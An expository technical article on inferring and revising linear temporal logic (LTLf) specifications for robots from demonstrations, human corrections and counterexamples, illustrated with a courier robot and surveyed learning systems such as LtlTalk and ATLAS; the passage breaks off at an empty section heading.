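# Revising inferred temporal specifications from human corrections and counterexamples

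## What is an inferred temporal specification, and why does it need revising?

A temporal specification is a formal statement of what must happen during a task, in what order, and what must not happen. Engineers use temporal specifications to plan a robot's actions and to check whether a system behaves as it should. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) distinguishes two ways to get one. A person can supply it, either as a formula or in an easier format such as structured English or a graphical interface. Alternatively, a program can learn it from examples of good behaviour, and sometimes bad behaviour. A specification learned this way is called an inferred specification.

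Inference is attractive because many people who could never write the formula can still judge whether an execution was acceptable. But a handful of examples fits many formulas, so the program's choice is a guess, and planning software follows that guess exactly. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), a paper on translating English into temporal formulas, notes that formal verification guarantees that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what its human author meant. If the specification differs from what the person meant, the robot keeps doing the wrong thing until somebody objects and the program changes the formula.

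### Propositions, traces and LTLf

One example, adapted from *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026), is a courier robot that picks up and delivers parcels. The propositions p, "the robot picks up a parcel", and d, "the robot delivers a parcel", describe its work. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact that the learner (the program that infers the formula) can observe at each step. The record omits the robot's route, speed and battery level unless somebody has defined propositions for them.

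A trace records one execution by listing, in order, the set of propositions true at each step. The trace {p};{d} is a pickup followed by a delivery. In {p};∅;{d}, neither happens during the middle step, and in {p,d} both happen in a single step. How long a step lasts is a choice. Tumova and colleagues describe one convention in which a new step begins whenever the set of true propositions changes, and another in which the system reads the propositions at fixed intervals. A ten-minute drive between pickup and delivery is one empty step under the first convention and possibly hundreds under the second, so "at the next step" can mean different things on two robots.

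Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for rules about order and timing that goes back to work by Pnueli in 1977. It originally described executions that never end. A courier's errand does end, and the version for finite traces, LTLf, is the one that fits it; *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) credits it to De Giacomo and Vardi in 2013. Formulas combine propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with four temporal operators. For a trace with n steps, numbered from 0 to n − 1, the operators have these meanings, where φ and ψ stand for any formulas:

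| Operator | Reading | When it holds at step i |
|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | step i + 1 exists, and φ holds there |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds at some step j with i ≤ j < n |
| G φ | always | φ holds at every step j with i ≤ j < n |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds at some step j with i ≤ j < n, and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The formula then accepts the trace; otherwise it rejects it.

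Suppose the person wants the robot to carry one parcel at a time, so every pickup must be followed by a delivery, with no other pickup in between. In LTLf, this one-at-a-time rule is G(p → X(¬p U d)). The rule accepts the trace {p};{d}. At step 0 there is a pickup, so X(¬p U d) must hold, which means ¬p U d must hold at step 1. It does, because d is true at step 1. At step 1 there is no pickup, so the if-then is true automatically.

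The rule rejects the trace {p};{p};{d}. The pickup at step 0 again requires ¬p U d at step 1. The first delivery from there on is at step 2, so ¬p would have to hold at step 1, but the robot picks up a second parcel then. A looser rule, G(p → F d), accepts the trace because each pickup is followed by a delivery.

X φ is false at the last step of a finite trace, whatever φ is, because no next step exists. The one-at-a-time rule therefore rejects {p,d}, where the only delivery coincides with the pickup. The loose rule accepts {p,d}, because F counts the present step as part of the future. Many authors also use a "weak next", which is always true at the last step. If it replaced X, the one-at-a-time rule would accept {p,d}, but also an errand that stops right after a pickup, with the parcel still on board. Some formulas that can be satisfied on infinite traces are false on every finite one.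 *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) gives the example of G X p, which is equivalent to false over finite traces because the last step always violates it.

### Two ways to be wrong

The target is the formula that captures what the person wants, and the hypothesis is the learner's current formula. The person labels some traces acceptable and others unacceptable. A hypothesis is consistent with those labels if it accepts every trace labelled acceptable and no trace labelled unacceptable. A counterexample is a trace that the hypothesis classifies differently from the person.

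A formula can be consistent with every labeled example and still miss the intended rule. Learners usually prefer small formulas, partly because people have to read them and partly because, without a size limit, one can always write a formula that merely lists the differences between the good and bad traces (Neider and Roy, 2025, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*). In Roy and Huang's example, the learner starts from two labels, {p};{d} acceptable and {p,d} unacceptable. The smallest formula consistent with them, counting a negated proposition as one symbol, is ¬d, meaning that the robot makes no delivery at the first step. This rule has almost nothing to do with a courier's job. If the negation sign counts separately, ¬d ties with X d, "there is a delivery at the second step", which is a different rule but not much better. Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal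 Properties*, note that several smallest formulas, not equivalent to one another, may fit the same examples.

If a hypothesis accepts a trace that the person rejects, the learner has to strengthen it so that it accepts fewer traces. If it rejects a trace that the person accepts, the learner has to weaken it so that it accepts more. Three candidate rules for the courier show both cases. The next-step rule, G(p → X d), requires a delivery immediately after each pickup.

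| Trace | Next-step rule G(p → X d) | One-at-a-time rule G(p → X(¬p U d)) | Loose rule G(p → F d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p};{d} | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| {p};∅;{d} | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| {p};{p};{d} | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| {p,d} | rejects | rejects | accepts |

Suppose the target is the one-at-a-time rule. The trace {p};{p};{d} is a counterexample to the loose rule, which accepts it and so needs strengthening, while {p};∅;{d} is a counterexample to the next-step rule, which rejects it and so needs weakening. Some hypotheses need both changes. The formula F d, "a delivery happens at some point", accepts the unwanted trace {p};{p};{d} and rejects a shift in which no parcels come in and the robot rightly does nothing.

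The two errors look different to a person watching the robot. A robot that plans with the loose rule will eventually collect a second parcel while carrying the first, and the person can see it happen. A robot that plans with the next-step rule does nothing forbidden, but it may leave a parcel on the shelf because the customer is two steps away. Never picking anything up satisfies the rule, because G(p → …) is true of any trace in which p never holds. A person who notices only bad actions could miss this error for a long time.

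### Why good demonstrations are not enough

All three rules in the table accept {p};{d}, so that demonstration cannot distinguish them. A good demonstration with a pause in it, {p};∅;{d}, eliminates the next-step rule. But no good demonstration can eliminate the loose rule, because it accepts every trace that the one-at-a-time rule accepts. Nor can one eliminate the formula "true", which accepts everything. For this reason, Neider and Roy call learning from positive examples alone "inherently ill-posed".

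The difficulty is older than temporal logic learning. In 1967 Gold studied a learner that receives members of an unknown language (a set of strings) one at a time and revises its guess after each. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) recounts his proof that no such learner can succeed in general if the candidates include every finite language and at least one infinite one, and that a learner can succeed if it also receives negative examples. The result applies to LTLf because a formula can spell out any finite list of traces, and the formula "true" accepts infinitely many. In 1980 Angluin identified the condition required for learning from positive examples. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) restates it as the requirement that each candidate language have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its own members that no strictly smaller candidate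 contains in full.

One way around this obstacle is to limit the size of the formula, which leaves finitely many candidates, and choose one that is as strong as possible among those that fit. Neider and Roy describe a method that looks for a formula within a size limit that accepts all the demonstrations and that no other such formula strictly strengthens. The learner then no longer chooses "true", but its rule is now more likely to be too strict than too loose. Given only {p};{d}, a learner that picks the strongest of the three courier rules will pick the next-step rule, and someone will then need to show it a slower delivery to correct it.

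Rejected traces provide information that good demonstrations cannot, but even the two together may not determine a single formula. For most fragments of LTL over finite traces, ten Cate and colleagues proved that some formulas cannot be separated from every alternative by any finite set of positive and negative examples. Their simplest case applies directly to the courier. "The robot delivers eventually" and "the robot delivers within a thousand steps" agree on every trace of up to a thousand steps, and for any finite set of labelled traces, one can pick a deadline longer than all of them. This is consistent with Gold's result, because his learner may reach the right formula and stay there without any finite amount of evidence proving that it has. In practice, learners search a bounded class of formulas, and any guarantee of finding the target depends on the target being in that class.

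### The revision loop

Since the first hypothesis is a guess, learning from corrections takes the form of a loop:

1. The learner infers a hypothesis from whatever examples it has.
2. The robot acts on the hypothesis, or shows the person an execution that it is considering.
3. The person lets the execution stand or corrects it. A correction is anything a person does or says to show that the execution was wrong or should have gone differently.
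4. The learner updates the hypothesis. It may search afresh with a logic solver for a formula that fits all the labels, strike candidates from a stored list, or shift probability from some formulas to others.
5. The robot acts again, now on the revised formula.

Roy and Huang trace one pass through such a loop for the courier. Their learner holds G(p → F X d), which requires each pickup to be followed by a delivery at a later step. Both this formula and the one-at-a-time rule agree with the two initial labels, so the learner constructs a trace on which they differ, {p};{p};{d}, and asks the user about it. The user rejects the trace, which refutes the current hypothesis, and the one-at-a-time rule replaces it. The full run needed 16 labelled traces, including the initial two, when the learner had a natural-language hint that the object should be delivered after a pickup, and 20 without the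 hint. The "user" was a program that knew the target formula and never made a mistake, and the experiment did not run a robot. Labelling 16 traces for a rule with two propositions is a fair amount to ask of a person, though 16 is far fewer than the number of possible formulas.

In robotics as of 2026, different projects cover different parts of the loop. *Video2STL* (2026) covers the inference step. A vision-language model proposes formulas from demonstrations of a robot arm handling objects (eight demonstrations for a task of pushing a cube to a goal), and recorded expert trajectories are then used to set the time limits and filter the proposals. The formulas are in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that works with continuous measurements and explicit time limits. Because the expert runs are all positive examples, filtering against them can catch a formula that is too strong but not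 one that is too weak. The recordings may also be unreliable, which is the subject of *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026).

Other systems start from an instruction and let the user correct the interpretation before the system acts. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) presents LIMP, which translates a spoken-style request into an LTL formula and shows the user its interpretation. If the user objects in words, LIMP generates the formula again. Catching an error at this stage takes little effort, provided the user can spot it in the interpretation.

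*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) comes closest to the whole loop, in simulation. Its agent plays Minecraft under standing instructions such as "sleep at night". It represents each rule as a finite automaton, a small state machine that reads a trace and accepts or rejects it. Finite automata can express everything LTLf can and somewhat more. A language model answers questions about whether a given trace fits the instruction, and the agent tests what it has learned by acting. If the automaton accepts an execution that fails to reach the goal, that trace goes back to the learner as a counterexample. People supply counterexamples only for the standing rules, where the instruction may be ambiguous. In five trials of collecting diamonds while sleeping at night, the agent found a diamond and kept the rule every time. Two agents that write program code instead never did both in the same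 trial, even with an added check meant to enforce the rule. With five trials per condition, this is a demonstration, and the comparison mostly shows the benefit of keeping a rule in force throughout an execution. It does not measure how well people's corrections repair a rule.

People often correct a physical robot by pushing its arm. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) studies people who step in during a robot's planned motion, and connects these interventions with perceived violations of task constraints: the task is not progressing, something looks unsafe, or the person would prefer it done another way. Each is a reason to revise a specification, but the push isn't labeled with the one that applies. Other human feedback leaves the specification's formula unchanged. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025), an expert writes the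 formula for a navigation task and people's preferences adjust only the weights on its parts, so no amount of feedback can add a requirement that the expert left out.

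## What does a correction tell the learner?

Suppose the courier robot picks up one parcel, then a second, and a person presses the stop button. The learner now has only the trace {p};{p} and the fact that the person objected. The person might be objecting to the whole errand, to the second pickup, or to how long the errand is taking. Each interpretation eliminates different formulas, and a wrong interpretation can eliminate the correct formula.

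### Readings of the same objection

Under the weakest reading, a correction is a negative label on the whole trace. The learner records that the trace {p};{p} is unacceptable as a complete execution and assumes nothing about which step was wrong.

Alternatively, the learner can treat the trace as a bad prefix. A finite trace is a bad prefix of a formula if the formula rejects it and every longer trace that begins with it. A learner that interprets a stop at step k this way assumes the harm was already done by step k.

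A judgement on one action is more specific. The learner assumes that the execution could still have succeeded until the last action made that impossible. This assumption is fragile because people react late, and some reward progress on the task instead of judging the latest action.

The person may also repair the execution. Suppose the robot planned {p};{p};{d}, and the person removes the second parcel and sends the robot off with the first, which gives {p};{d}. The learner can then label the original trace unacceptable and the repaired one acceptable, or infer only that the repaired trace is at least as good as the original.

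The table applies these readings to the three courier rules and to a fourth candidate, G ¬p, under which the robot never picks anything up.

| What the learner concludes | Next-step rule G(p → X d) | One-at-a-time rule G(p → X(¬p U d)) | Loose rule G(p → F d) | Never pick up G ¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p};{p} is unacceptable as a complete execution | survives | survives | survives | survives |
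| {p};{p} is a bad prefix | survives | survives | eliminated | survives |
| {p} could still have ended well, but {p};{p} could not | survives | survives | eliminated | eliminated |
| {p};{p};{d} is unacceptable and {p};{d} is acceptable | survives | survives | eliminated | eliminated |
| {p};{d} is at least as good as {p};{p};{d} | survives | survives | survives | survives |

The next-step rule survives every time, because it rejects what the person disliked and accepts {p};{d}.

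### Unfinished or beyond repair

A plain negative label tells the learner little here because a formula can reject a trace for two different reasons: the trace is unfinished, or it is a bad prefix, which no continuation can make acceptable. The one-at-a-time rule rejects {p} as a complete execution because it requires something to hold at the step after a pickup, and {p} has no such step. Adding a delivery gives {p};{d}, which the rule accepts, so {p} is unfinished but not a bad prefix.

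With {p};{p} the situation is different. The second pickup has already broken the "until" at step 1, and nothing that happens later changes what was true at that step, so the rule rejects every continuation. (Had the robot handed over the first parcel in the same step, the trace would be {p};{p,d}, which a further delivery makes acceptable.)

The loose rule also rejects {p};{p}, but only because the trace is unfinished. The rule has no bad prefixes, because appending {d} to any trace gives every pickup a delivery at the same step or later. A learner that interprets the stop as a bad prefix can therefore discard the loose rule immediately, while one that records only a negative label can't.

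The bad-prefix reading gives the learner more information, but it depends on when the person pressed the button. A late stop is fairly harmless. If the robot has idled for a step after the second pickup, the record is {p};{p};∅, which is still a bad prefix because every continuation of a bad prefix is one. However, a learner that assumes the last action caused the violation would wrongly pick out the idling.

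An early stop does more damage. If the person sees the robot reaching for the second parcel and stops it before the pickup registers, the record is {p};∅. This is not a bad prefix under the one-at-a-time rule, because {p};∅;{d} is acceptable. A learner that treats it as one therefore eliminates the target rule and keeps the next-step rule, for which {p};∅ is a bad prefix. The same error occurs when the person stops the robot out of impatience. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* lists a lack of progress among the reasons people step in, but a robot that has been driving around with one parcel can still satisfy the one-at-a-time rule by delivering it. The bad-prefix reading is safe only if people stop the robot for a violation that has already occurred.

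### Forbidden, or only worse?

A repaired execution seems to be much better evidence than a stop because it includes something the person wanted, but it doesn't show what was wrong with the original. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee down to a table beside a seated person. The person may push the arm because it is holding the mug at an angle that will spill the coffee, or because it is moving the mug higher above the table than they like. Only the spill is a failure of the task.

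Suppose the courier robot delivers a parcel after two idle steps, {p};∅;∅;{d}, and the person corrects this to {p};{d}. The person may mean that idling is forbidden, but more likely they just wanted the parcel sooner. An LTLf formula can only accept or reject a trace, so a learner that labels the original unacceptable has to find a formula that rejects it. The one-at-a-time rule accepts both traces, so it is eliminated. The next-step rule fits, and the courier ends up with a rule that is far too strict for someone who only wanted faster delivery.

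Treating the pair as a comparison avoids this mistake but gives up most of the information. It eliminates only the formulas that accept the original and reject the repair.

The repaired execution may not be acceptable either. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) gives the example of a person who can correct only one robot arm at a time. In the final trajectory, the robot keeps the right distance from an obstacle in some sections and holds a bag correctly in others, but does not do both throughout. A formula that requires both at every step would reject this trajectory, so a learner that labels the trajectory acceptable discards the rule the person was trying to teach.

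Before a robot interacts with anyone, its designers have usually decided what it should learn from a correction. Mehta and Losey (2023) write in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that existing methods mostly handle one kind of physical teaching or combine some kinds.

### A push as evidence about costs

In much of the research on physical corrections, the robot learns a cost function instead of a formula, so it does not have to decide whether its original motion was forbidden or only worse than the corrected one. The cost function assigns a number to every possible motion, and the robot plans the motion with the lowest cost. A correction is evidence that these numbers are wrong.

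In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, worked out how a robot arm could learn this way in the middle of a task. Conventional controllers yield to a push and return to the planned path as soon as the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues assume instead that people push for a reason. They describe a motion by a list of features, such as the distance from the table, and give each feature a weight. The person knows the right weights and the robot does not. (They write the objective as a reward to maximise, which is a cost with the sign reversed.)

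When the person pushes, the robot first estimates the trajectory that the person intended. It bends its planned trajectory in the direction of the push, smoothly, so that neighbouring points move too. Then it adds up each feature along both trajectories and adjusts its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (feature totals of the intended trajectory − feature totals of the planned trajectory)

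The constant α sets the size of the adjustment. If the intended trajectory stays farther from the person than the planned one does, the weight on that distance increases, and the robot plans the rest of the motion with the new weight. The rule follows from a probabilistic model in which people tend to choose corrections that have a high reward and change the robot's plan only slightly. It requires only that the intended trajectory be better than the planned one, so nobody has to decide whether the planned one was forbidden.

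The researchers tried this with ten people and a robot arm carrying a cup. Participants had to get the arm to keep the cup upright, keep it near the table, and keep it away from a laptop. Compared with a conventional controller, the learning robot needed significantly less force and less time in contact, and its motion came closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the conventional controller. They did not find it significantly more predictable. The experimenters chose the objective and showed participants the desired motion beforehand, so the study measures how well people can convey a goal they were given and doesn't test how well the robot can infer a goal that only the person knows.

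This approach mainly misses order, which a temporal formula would capture. If one feature counts pickups and another counts deliveries, then {p};{p};{d};{d} and {p};{d};{p};{d} have identical totals. A person who corrects the first sequence to the second has taught the courier's most important rule, but the weights do not change. An engineer could add a feature for the number of parcels on board, but only after realising that it matters. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the relevant features are given, and they note that preferences about the timing of a motion would need a different approach. However, a correction such as "a little lower, please" is easy to express as a change in a weight, while LTLf can express it only if somebody has defined a proposition with a height limit.

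Both approaches have to separate what the person meant to change from what changed by accident. Pushing a robot's arm down towards a table can easily tilt the cup it is holding, and the update above treats the tilt as intentional. The 2018 follow-up, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, proposes that the robot identify the single feature the person was most likely trying to change and adjust only that feature's weight.

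Losey and colleagues compared the two updates in a study with twelve people. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features were wrong, adjusting one weight at a time gave significantly more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, this method was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. Interaction time and force did not differ significantly. Eleven of the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told all twelve how each version interpreted corrections, which presumably helped.

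A push can also concern something outside the feature list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) observes that such a push looks irrelevant to the robot because it achieves none of the robot's candidate objectives well, and proposes that the robot learn less from it.

### Near misses

When a repaired trace differs from the original in several places, each difference is a possible reason for the correction, so a repair with fewer differences leaves a formula learner with fewer explanations to consider. This idea goes back to Winston's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis. *Learning structural descriptions from examples* uses the term "near miss" for a negative example that is very similar to a positive one, ideally differing in a single respect.

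In *Lecture 15*, recorded decades later, Winston explains the method with a toy arch made of two upright blocks with a third lying across them. The program stores the arch as a network of relations, such as "supports". The teacher then shows it the same blocks without the support relations and says that this is not an arch. Only the support relations differ, so the program changes "supports" to "must support". Next the teacher pushes the uprights together, and the program adds "must not touch". When the teacher paints the top block red and says that it is still an arch, the program stops requiring the top to be white. Near misses make the description more specific, which for a formula means strengthening it, and positive examples make it more general, which means weakening it.

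Each example teaches something definite, but someone has to choose it well. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015), in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, point out that Winston's teacher had to know how the program represented the concept internally. Their program, ALIGN, finds near misses itself by searching its memory for very similar examples with different labels, then turns the differences into requirements and prohibitions. On a set of 60 map regions, such as bays and peninsulas, its best accuracy was 77%, against 62% for a version without near misses. The researchers also found that conclusions from a single comparison are often too specific, so ALIGN drops conditions that later examples do not support.

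A near miss can leave the learner unsure of the rule, because one small change to a trace can have several descriptions. This is true even of corrections, which seem an ideal source of near misses because the person starts from what the robot did and changes only what bothers them. For example, inserting a pickup into {p};{d} to get {p};{p};{d} also moves the delivery from the second step to the third. The learner could conclude that the robot must not pick anything up at the second step, that it must deliver at the second step, or that it may pick up only one parcel per errand. All three explain the pair, but none is the one-at-a-time rule. The learner also needs acceptable traces similar to the near miss. An acceptable {p};∅;{d} would eliminate the fixed delivery time, and an acceptable {p};{d};{p};{d} would eliminate the limit of one parcel per errand.

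### LtlTalk: negative examples from a good demonstration

If the robot has not yet done anything wrong, a near miss has to come from somewhere else. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, argue against asking the user to demonstrate a failure. They write that users can easily show how to accomplish a task but are "confused when asked to show how not to accomplish the task". They cite no experiment for this claim and their evaluation does not test it, but it is plausible because there are many ways to fail to fetch a parcel, and most would teach the learner nothing.

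Their program, LtlTalk, takes a description in ordinary words and one good demonstration from the user, then generates negative examples from the demonstration using two assumptions. The first, "no excessive trace", is that the user stops as soon as the task is done, so LtlTalk labels every proper prefix of the demonstration unacceptable. It would derive the negative example {p} from {p};{d}.

The second, "no excessive effort", is that the user does not do more than the task requires. It matters for complex actions, which Gavran (2022) describes in *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods* as consisting of several primitive ones. If the user picks up two items in one action, LtlTalk also creates a version in which the robot picks up only one, and labels that version unacceptable.

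These are near misses in Winston's sense, and the learner must treat them as labels on whole traces. {p} is a prefix of the acceptable trace {p};{d}, so treating it as a bad prefix would contradict the demonstration it came from.

LtlTalk works in a simulated grid of wet and dry tiles, where a robot collects coloured items. A constraint solver searches for formulas that accept the demonstration and reject all the generated negative examples, favouring small formulas whose symbols match the user's words. By default it returns five candidates, each with at most four distinct subformulas.

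The program then chooses among the candidates by asking the user questions. It takes the two best-ranked formulas and constructs a distinguishing world, which is a starting layout and a robot behaviour that satisfies one formula but not the other. The solver keeps the layout simple and the behaviour short so that the user can judge them at a glance. The layout has to change because "pick up one red item" and "pick up every red item" mean the same thing when there is only one red item.

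In the paper's example, the user asks for one red item from a certain tile and demonstrates it. LtlTalk has four candidate formulas: pick one red item there, pick one item of any colour, pick every red item, and cross a wet tile before picking every red item. It first shows the robot picking up a green triangle from the tile, and the user rejects this, which eliminates "any colour". It then shows the robot taking one of two red items without having crossed a wet tile, and the user accepts. The acceptance is as useful as the rejection, because it eliminates the two candidates that were too strong and leaves only the correct formula.

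Gavran and colleagues tested LtlTalk on ten tasks they had written themselves, each with a prepared demonstration, and ran each task five times. LtlTalk found the target in at least four of the five runs for eight tasks. It asked 2.4 questions on average, and no task averaged four or more. The average waiting time was 9.6 seconds, and the longest average for any task was 19.1 seconds. The tests measured how many questions the method needs and how fast the solver is, but not how reliably people answer.

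Both failures came from the size limit, since the target formulas had size five. Raising the limit recovered one of them. The other task was to get one item from each of two places, in either order. A demonstration has to visit one place first, and the program returned a shorter formula that required that order. Neither assumption produces a trace that would correct this, because the correction needs a positive example that visits the places in the opposite order. With two demonstrations per task and a size limit of five, LtlTalk found the right formula.

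Further runs show how much each ingredient contributes:

| Version of LtlTalk | Runs that recovered the target (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 38 |
| Without the assumption of no excessive trace | 16 |
| Without questions, taking the top-ranked candidate | 15 |
| Without hints from the user's words | 9 |

The target was among the initial five candidates in 38 runs, the same number in which LtlTalk recovered it. The questions evidently work well once the target is on the list, and the difficult part is getting it there. Dropping "no excessive effort" mattered much less: with the size limit at five, LtlTalk solved one fewer task.

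### When a demonstration contains too much

Both assumptions are guesses about the user, but LtlTalk treats the resulting labels as hard constraints. If one label is a false negative, meaning that the user would accept the trace, the target violates a constraint and never becomes a candidate. The user's answers can't recover it, because the questions only choose among candidates.

Sloppy demonstrations do not always cause this. Gavran and colleagues stress that the user need not demonstrate the task optimally, which is true of detours on the way to the goal. If the user wanders around the grid before picking up the red item, every prefix that ends before the pickup is incomplete, so the labels are correct. The detour may still suggest irrelevant formulas, for instance if the robot crossed a wet tile, but a question can eliminate those.

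A detour after the goal, however, can mislead the learner. Suppose the user picks up the red item and then drives the robot back to where it started, just to be tidy. The prefix that ends with the pickup already accomplishes the task, but LtlTalk labels that prefix unacceptable and searches for a formula that requires the return trip.

Redundant actions cause a similar problem. If the person wants at least one red item and grabs two together, the "no excessive effort" assumption turns the acceptable one-item version into a negative example. A needless blue item picked up separately on the way is less of a problem. The paper first applies the assumption to every primitive action, so leaving out the blue item would produce a false negative. But the procedure it then describes only replaces a complex action with a smaller one, so it leaves a single-item pickup unchanged.

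The assumption of no excessive trace fits some specifications much better than others. LtlTalk handles only one-off tasks, for which some finite trace guarantees that the formula is satisfied. Once the robot has the red item, for example, every continuation satisfies the formula. Such a trace is called a good prefix, the opposite of a bad prefix. The courier's one-at-a-time rule has no good prefix, because one more undelivered parcel can always break it. A robot can satisfy a standing rule like this at many points during a run, including before it has done anything.

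For a rule like that, even a perfect demonstration produces false negatives. In {p};{d};{p};{d}, the robot delivers two parcels one at a time. The proper prefix {p};{d} is acceptable, but the learner's assumption makes it a negative example. One formula that fits the resulting labels is F(d ∧ X F d), "deliver at least twice". Waiting for the first parcel causes the same problem, because in ∅;{p};{d} the robot breaks no rule during the prefix ∅. If the user later demonstrates a single delivery, {p};{d}, the learner has the same trace with both labels, and no formula can satisfy them.

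## How does a counterexample change the formula?

A counterexample shows that the learner's formula is wrong but not which formula should replace it. Suppose the courier robot follows the loose rule, G(p → F d), and a person has accepted the trace {p};{d}. The robot then collects a second parcel while carrying the first, and the person rejects {p};{p};{d}. The loose rule accepts this trace, so the learner has to replace the rule, but many formulas accept {p};{d} and reject {p};{p};{d}. The learner can pick the smallest of them, pick the one most similar to the loose rule, or keep them all and request labels for more traces. All of these methods assume that the labels are correct.

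### Solving again for the smallest formula

The simplest update ignores the old formula. The learner adds the new label to its list and searches from scratch for the smallest formula consistent with the whole list. Neider and Gavran do this with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of constraints. For a given size n, the constraints describe an unknown formula with n parts:

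1. The parts have numbers from 1 to n, and part n is the whole formula. Some variables record which proposition or operator each part is, and others record which lower-numbered parts an operator applies to.
2. For every labelled trace, a variable y(i, t) records whether part i holds at step t. Further constraints make these variables follow the meaning of the operators. If part i is "next" applied to part j, for example, y(i, t) must equal y(j, t + 1), and on a finite trace it must be false at the last step.
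3. The whole formula must hold at step 0 of every accepted trace and fail at step 0 of every rejected one.

If the solver finds an assignment, the learner reads the formula off it. Otherwise, no formula of size n fits, and the learner tries n + 1. Since it starts at n = 1, the first formula it finds has the smallest possible size. Neider and Gavran proved that the search always ends, provided no trace carries both labels. Their version works on infinite traces that end in a repeating loop. *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) presents a similar learner for LTLf.

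For the courier, no formula of size 1 works, because a lone proposition is evaluated only at step 0 and both traces begin with {p}. At size 2 the solver finds X d, "there is a delivery at the second step". If a negated proposition counts as one symbol, X ¬p, "there is no pickup at the second step", also fits, and no other formula of that size does. Neither formula expresses the general rule. X d allows a robot that delivers at the second step to collect parcels for the rest of the day and never deliver them. It also rejects ∅;{p};{d}, in which the robot waits one step before a valid errand.

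More labels help, though slowly. If the person accepts {p};∅;{d}, that label refutes X d but leaves X ¬p. Accepting ∅;{p};{d} then refutes X ¬p. The smallest consistent formula can never shrink as labels accumulate, because a formula that fits the longer list also fits the shorter one. Camacho and McIlraith's algorithm therefore continues its search from the current formula size after each counterexample. Two successive hypotheses may still have nothing in common in their content.

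Camacho and McIlraith found the same bias towards shortcuts in a planning problem. They defined four behaviours, each shipping five orders in a different fixed sequence, and used the learner to distinguish one behaviour from the other three. Most of the learned formulas had size 3. One formula classified every test trace correctly but required only that order 5 stay unshipped until a particular condition on the available stacks held. Given how this environment works, that is enough to recognise the behaviour, but it would be a poor instruction for a robot because it leaves most of the shipping sequence open.

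Computation limits the method too. Finding a smallest formula is NP-hard even for very small fragments of the logic, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, as Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*. Neider and Gavran's solver frequently ran out of time on samples of more than about 2,000 traces. A person correcting a robot won't supply that many, so the size of the formula matters more. Camacho and McIlraith needed much more computation for target formulas larger than size 8.

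### Staying close to the old formula

Starting afresh is wasteful if the old formula was mostly right, for instance because an engineer wrote it. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor et al., 2024) presents ATLAS, a tool that lets the user put conditions on the shape of the new formula, including similarity to an old one. ATLAS treats the old formula as a tree that links each operator to the parts it applies to. The new formula must fit every labelled example. Among the formulas that do, ATLAS chooses one that keeps as many of the old links as possible, and it breaks ties by choosing the smallest.

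Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot arm with the specification F green ∧ G ¬red, which requires it to reach the green region and never enter the red one. The designer later decides that the arm should also visit a blue region, and labels some executions accordingly. ATLAS returns F green ∧ G ¬red ∧ F blue. It solved all 20 randomly generated problems of this kind, in 37 seconds on average. Neider and Gavran's solver, which had to list formulas from the smallest up until it reached an acceptable one, solved one of the 20 within three minutes. The test was favourable because the rejected traces were produced by negating one part of the ideal specification at a time, which isolates each requirement in a way that a person's corrections may not.

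In the courier's case, swapping one operator is enough to fit both labels. The only swap that works is replacing F with X in the loose rule, which gives the next-step rule, G(p → X d). Unlike X d, the revised formula still covers every pickup. But it now requires a delivery at the next step, although the person objected only to the second pickup.

"Nearest" also depends on how distance is measured. The loose rule's tree has four links, and replacing F with X breaks two of them. ATLAS's objective would favour a formula that keeps all four and adds a clause, such as G(p → F d) ∧ X d. This formula is longer and keeps the whole of the old rule, but the new clause is the same arbitrary requirement on the second step that the smallest-formula learner produced.

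Suppose the person now accepts {p};∅;{d}. The next-step rule rejects this trace, so the learner has to weaken the rule. The right repair replaces d with ¬p U d, which adds two symbols and gives the one-at-a-time rule. A smaller repair changes only one symbol, replacing d with ¬p. The resulting formula, G(p → X ¬p), means "never pick up parcels at two consecutive steps". It fits all three labels but no longer requires the robot to deliver anything.

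A learner that prefers the smallest formula thus drops any requirement that the labels don't protect. A learner that prefers the formula nearest the old one keeps more of the old rule, including its mistakes, and a tiny edit can still remove the most important part. Labelled traces offer some protection in both cases. For example, an additional label marking {p};∅ as unacceptable rules out G(p → X ¬p).

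### Adding a requirement

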